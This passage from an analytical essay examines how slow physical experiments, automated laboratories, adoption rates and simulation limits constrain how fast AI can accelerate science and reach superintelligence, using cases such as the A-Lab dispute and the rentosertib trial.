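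The chemical reactions took about five days of the six months (six rounds of 20 hours each), if the laboratory can run all the plates in a round at once. Most of the remaining time presumably went on preparation, repairs to the process and waiting for machines. The first three rounds took four months and the last three took two, with almost the same number of plates, so a laboratory like this could probably become much faster before the reaction time limited it.

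### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. Its team reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based on earlier publications, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients. Other software then compared each product's X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target. If a recipe failed, an algorithm suggested another.

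Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the results and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also objected that the predictions gave each element its own position in the crystal, while in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The Berkeley team accepted that people could analyse the samples better but defended what the laboratory had achieved without human help.

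An error in the measuring step is particularly harmful in a loop, because the system uses the result to choose its next experiment. Running the loop faster would only produce misleading results faster. A specialised AI that reads X-ray patterns better could help, which supports the network argument, but someone would have to check it against samples of known structure.

### Newer laboratories

Automated laboratories now run around the clock on work ranging from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). Some recent systems leave more of the planning to AI.

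*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google prototype in which agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and plan the next round. The software keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks for problems such as collisions before sending commands to the robot. In one protein screen, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but an added control showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agents changed their design rules and the next round went better. People still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

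*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that measured and ranked chemicals for making a dye, within limits that people had set. In a separate test that replayed the stored data, the agent could choose which sample to measure next. It reached the best one at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The reduction is useful, but a random order is easy to beat, and the replay involved no new chemistry.

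A laboratory can run only the procedures that someone has built into it. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes agents that address this by developing new robot skills in simulation, then refining them in physical trials. In one experiment, the system carried out 19 robotic stages to make light-emitting particles in 96 wells, including eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goal and approved the plans. If this approach works widely, adding a procedure would no longer take months of engineering, which could help with the breadth that the fifth premise requires.

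Automated laboratories still run a narrow range of experiments. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes James Zou of Stanford University as saying that they mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

### The limit set by slow steps

If physical work takes up a share $p$ of a project's time, and thinking takes up the rest, then making the physical work $s_p$ times faster and the thinking $s_t$ times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

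$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{p}{s_p} + \dfrac{1-p}{s_t}}.$$

Suppose 40% of a project is physical work. Thinking 100 times faster, with no change in the physical pace, gives

$$S = \frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/100} \approx 2.5.$$

Once thinking is fast, almost all further gains have to come from faster laboratory work. Even instant thinking would speed up learning by a factor of at most 2.5, but combining fast thinking with a doubled physical pace gives a factor of $1/(0.2 + 0.006) \approx 4.9$.

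Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to finish a project in perhaps a tenth of the time that a large group of experts needs. If physical work takes up 40% of the time the experts need, the system would have to do that work at least four times faster, however good its thinking was. The experts would presumably already be running many experiments in parallel, so the system couldn't gain much just by doing the same.

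The formula assumes that the number of experiments stays fixed, but a better reasoner may need fewer, and halving the number of rounds halves the physical time. It could also use more equipment to replace a long series of rounds with one large round. Ten successive furnace tests of 500 hours take about seven months, while testing a thousand discs at once in a thousand furnaces takes three weeks. That works only if the system can list the promising candidates in advance. When each choice depends on the last result, extra furnaces help much less, and each test still takes 500 hours.

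Engineers can speed up some tests by making the conditions harsher, for example by heating an engine's ceramic coating to 1,500 °C instead of 1,400 °C. But the coating may then fail in a way it never would in the engine, so they have to run at least some tests at normal speed to check whether the shortcut is valid.

### Where the waiting has moved

Scientists already report this kind of delay. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

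Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments and data collection as the main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking AI output also takes time. Nearly half of the respondents who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking. Gamble points out that in many physical fields, checking the output means running the experiment.

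The survey's respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the results rely on their own estimates. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. If they were poor, it would make more sense to improve the reasoning than to build another laboratory.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) adds evidence from 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), in the company's economic scenarios today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These scenarios rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Even so, a ceiling of 16 is surprisingly low for fields with so little laboratory work. If the formula for slow steps applied exactly, about 6% of the work would remain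 slow at that ceiling.

Drug development has much longer physical steps. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Insilico says the early work, from choosing a biological target to choosing a molecule, took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. This stage usually takes several years. But reaching the Phase 3 trial took another five and a half years, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four more if all goes well. The whole project would then take about ten and a half years, and doing the early work instantly would save only about a seventh of that time.

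Better AI could still shorten the rest by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, finding suitable patients sooner or spotting problems earlier, but the effect of a year's treatment on a patient's lungs would still take a year to observe.

### Three routes to faster improvement

The network might overcome these delays if its improvements made further improvements easier. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways this could happen and compare them to genetic evolution, culture and cooperation among people.

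In the genetic route, AI systems design better code, training methods, chips or robot bodies for the next generation, which does the same for the one after. AI specialised in physical sectors could help with chips and robots, for instance by finding better materials, but it contributes little to better training methods, which researchers can test on computers.

The cultural route is reusable data, which includes anything that saves later systems from repeating work, such as a proof, a software tool or a set of measurements. Physical specialists could speed up this route most, because they can supply results that nobody could work out by reasoning alone. The Ginkgo project produced almost 150,000 data points, including many from mixtures that failed. Published papers often leave out failures, so a laboratory that records all of them may be more useful for training than its successes suggest.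 But developers could use the same data to train a single general model.

The cooperative route is division of labour, in which specialisation frees resources for further growth. It is the only one of the three routes that inherently needs a group of agents. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Physical specialists help only if they free something scarce. For example, a robot that loads plates frees a technician for other work, and a controller that needs less computation than the general model it replaces frees computing power.

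Genewein and colleagues also describe an "Embodied Bottleneck". If superintelligence requires new scientific concepts, someone has to test them against the physical world, and self-improvement may then slow to the pace of experiments. This would seriously limit the discovery of new physics, but would limit the search for better training methods much less.

More researchers could make up for part of the delay. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, the same budget pays for 18 times as many AI researchers after about two years. But they will also need laboratories, and the price of equipment such as furnaces doesn't fall that fast.

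### Robots that build robots

Some forecasters expect physical capacity to grow explosively. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots take over the physical work and build factories that produce more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology and fully automated thinking. Finally, manufacturing at the scale of atoms might shorten the doubling time to days.

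The best reason to take this seriously is that factories that can build other factories keep multiplying even if research stalls. In 2025 China installed 354,000 industrial robots, 59% of the world's total according to Candelon and Asséo, so the world installed about 600,000. Doubling that number ten times gives roughly 600 million, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten weeks at one doubling a week.

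Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and express limited confidence in its conclusions. The tenfold gain from directing people seems most plausible where workers spend much of the day waiting for parts or instructions. It seems less plausible where output depends on equipment that already runs all night, such as a furnace.

Copying a factory also has slow steps of its own. Robots need chips, motors, bearings and metals, and the slowest of these to expand limits the rest. If robot arms could double every year but chip production only every four years, the stock of robots would soon grow no faster than the supply of chips, unless designers found a way to use fewer of them. Forethought's researchers accept that natural resources set limits too, and discuss them in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

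### The case for slower adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a far slower change. They argue that AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. Like Tomašev and colleagues, they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit fully. Where mistakes are dangerous, people also want evidence of how AI performs in real use before they allow more of it.

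California's freeway ban on Waymo fits this account well, because it came despite the cars' good safety record. The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib also fits, because regulators will want results in patients however convincing the AI's reasoning was.

Scientists have adopted AI software much faster than robots. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues used AI every day. They can use a new model through a browser, while a new robot needs space, training, maintenance and often a redesigned workplace.

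Candelon and Asséo's forecast falls between these two. They expect robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo invests in this industry, which is a reason for caution about the dates. The order seems sensible, however, because factories are more predictable than homes.

Growth could be explosive in some places while adoption is slow in others. A company might build a robot factory in the desert that doubles its output every year while hospitals take a decade to approve a surgical robot. The slow places matter for the fifth premise because a superintelligence, on the wider definitions, has to outperform people in nearly all fields.

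### Where simulation can replace experiment

If a computer could simulate every experiment accurately, the physical world would hardly slow research. Simulation already replaces most trials where the rules are exact or well understood. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, chip designers test circuits in software before manufacturing them, and walking robots learn much of their balance in simulation.

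It works less well when small omissions change the result. Bai and colleagues' robots needed real force measurements to insert objects more precisely than their cameras and calibration allowed. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone will simulate new organisms or complex weather precisely over long periods. In the atmosphere, small errors grow roughly as

$$e(t) = e_0\, 2^{t/\tau}$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error and $\tau$ is the time it takes to double. If $\tau$ is two days, starting from measurements ten times more accurate extends a forecast by less than a week ($2 \log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ days). More computing power doesn't remove this limit.

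Computation can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find a protein that works. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that general models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded for 14 of them. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. At those rates, if successes were independent, testing 7 to 13 designs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If only one design in a thousand worked, the same chance would require testing about 3,000.

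However, a laboratory can test many designs on the same plate, so reducing the number of designs from 3,000 to 13 may save a lot of money but little time. The largest time savings come when a good simulation removes whole rounds of testing.

Small physical tests can mislead in the same way as simulations. In the Ginkgo project, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in 384-well plates. Another recipe produced more in the plates (0.78, though results varied widely) but less in tubes (2.77). Yields were probably higher in tubes because oxygen reaches the mixture more easily there. A system that relied on the plates alone might have discarded the recipe that was cheapest in tubes.

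A simulation of crystal structure could rule out many poor candidates for the turbine coating. But it would need accurate data on how the ceramic changes during hundreds of hours of heating, and someone still has to measure those changes if the ceramic is unfamiliar.

### Slow experiments and the single-model view

A single general model would also have to wait 500 hours for the furnace. So slow experiments alone are no reason to expect a network to reach superintelligence before a single model does. They delay both, unless superintelligence is defined only by the ability to think.

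By the definitions used here, the Ginkgo project was one model with instruments, so it fits the single-model view better than the network argument. GPT-5 sent designs to robots, incubators and a brightness reader, and people had written the robots' procedures. The project had no second AI system with protein knowledge that GPT-5 lacked.

Other parts of science look more like a network of general and specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues found that general models mostly help with analysis, programming and writing, while specialised models supply predictions and data for particular fields, with little overlap between the two. This is how scientists divide the work in 2026, and general models could take over more of it.

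Slow experiments help specialists whose data would take years to reproduce. Suppose a coating supplier has trained a model on 10,000 furnace tests of 500 hours each. A rival with 100 furnaces would need almost six years to repeat them, however well its general model could reason. The supplier could keep the results private and charge for access to its model, so the specialist model would still be needed. If it sold the data to the developer of a general model, it would lose its six-year lead over that developer.
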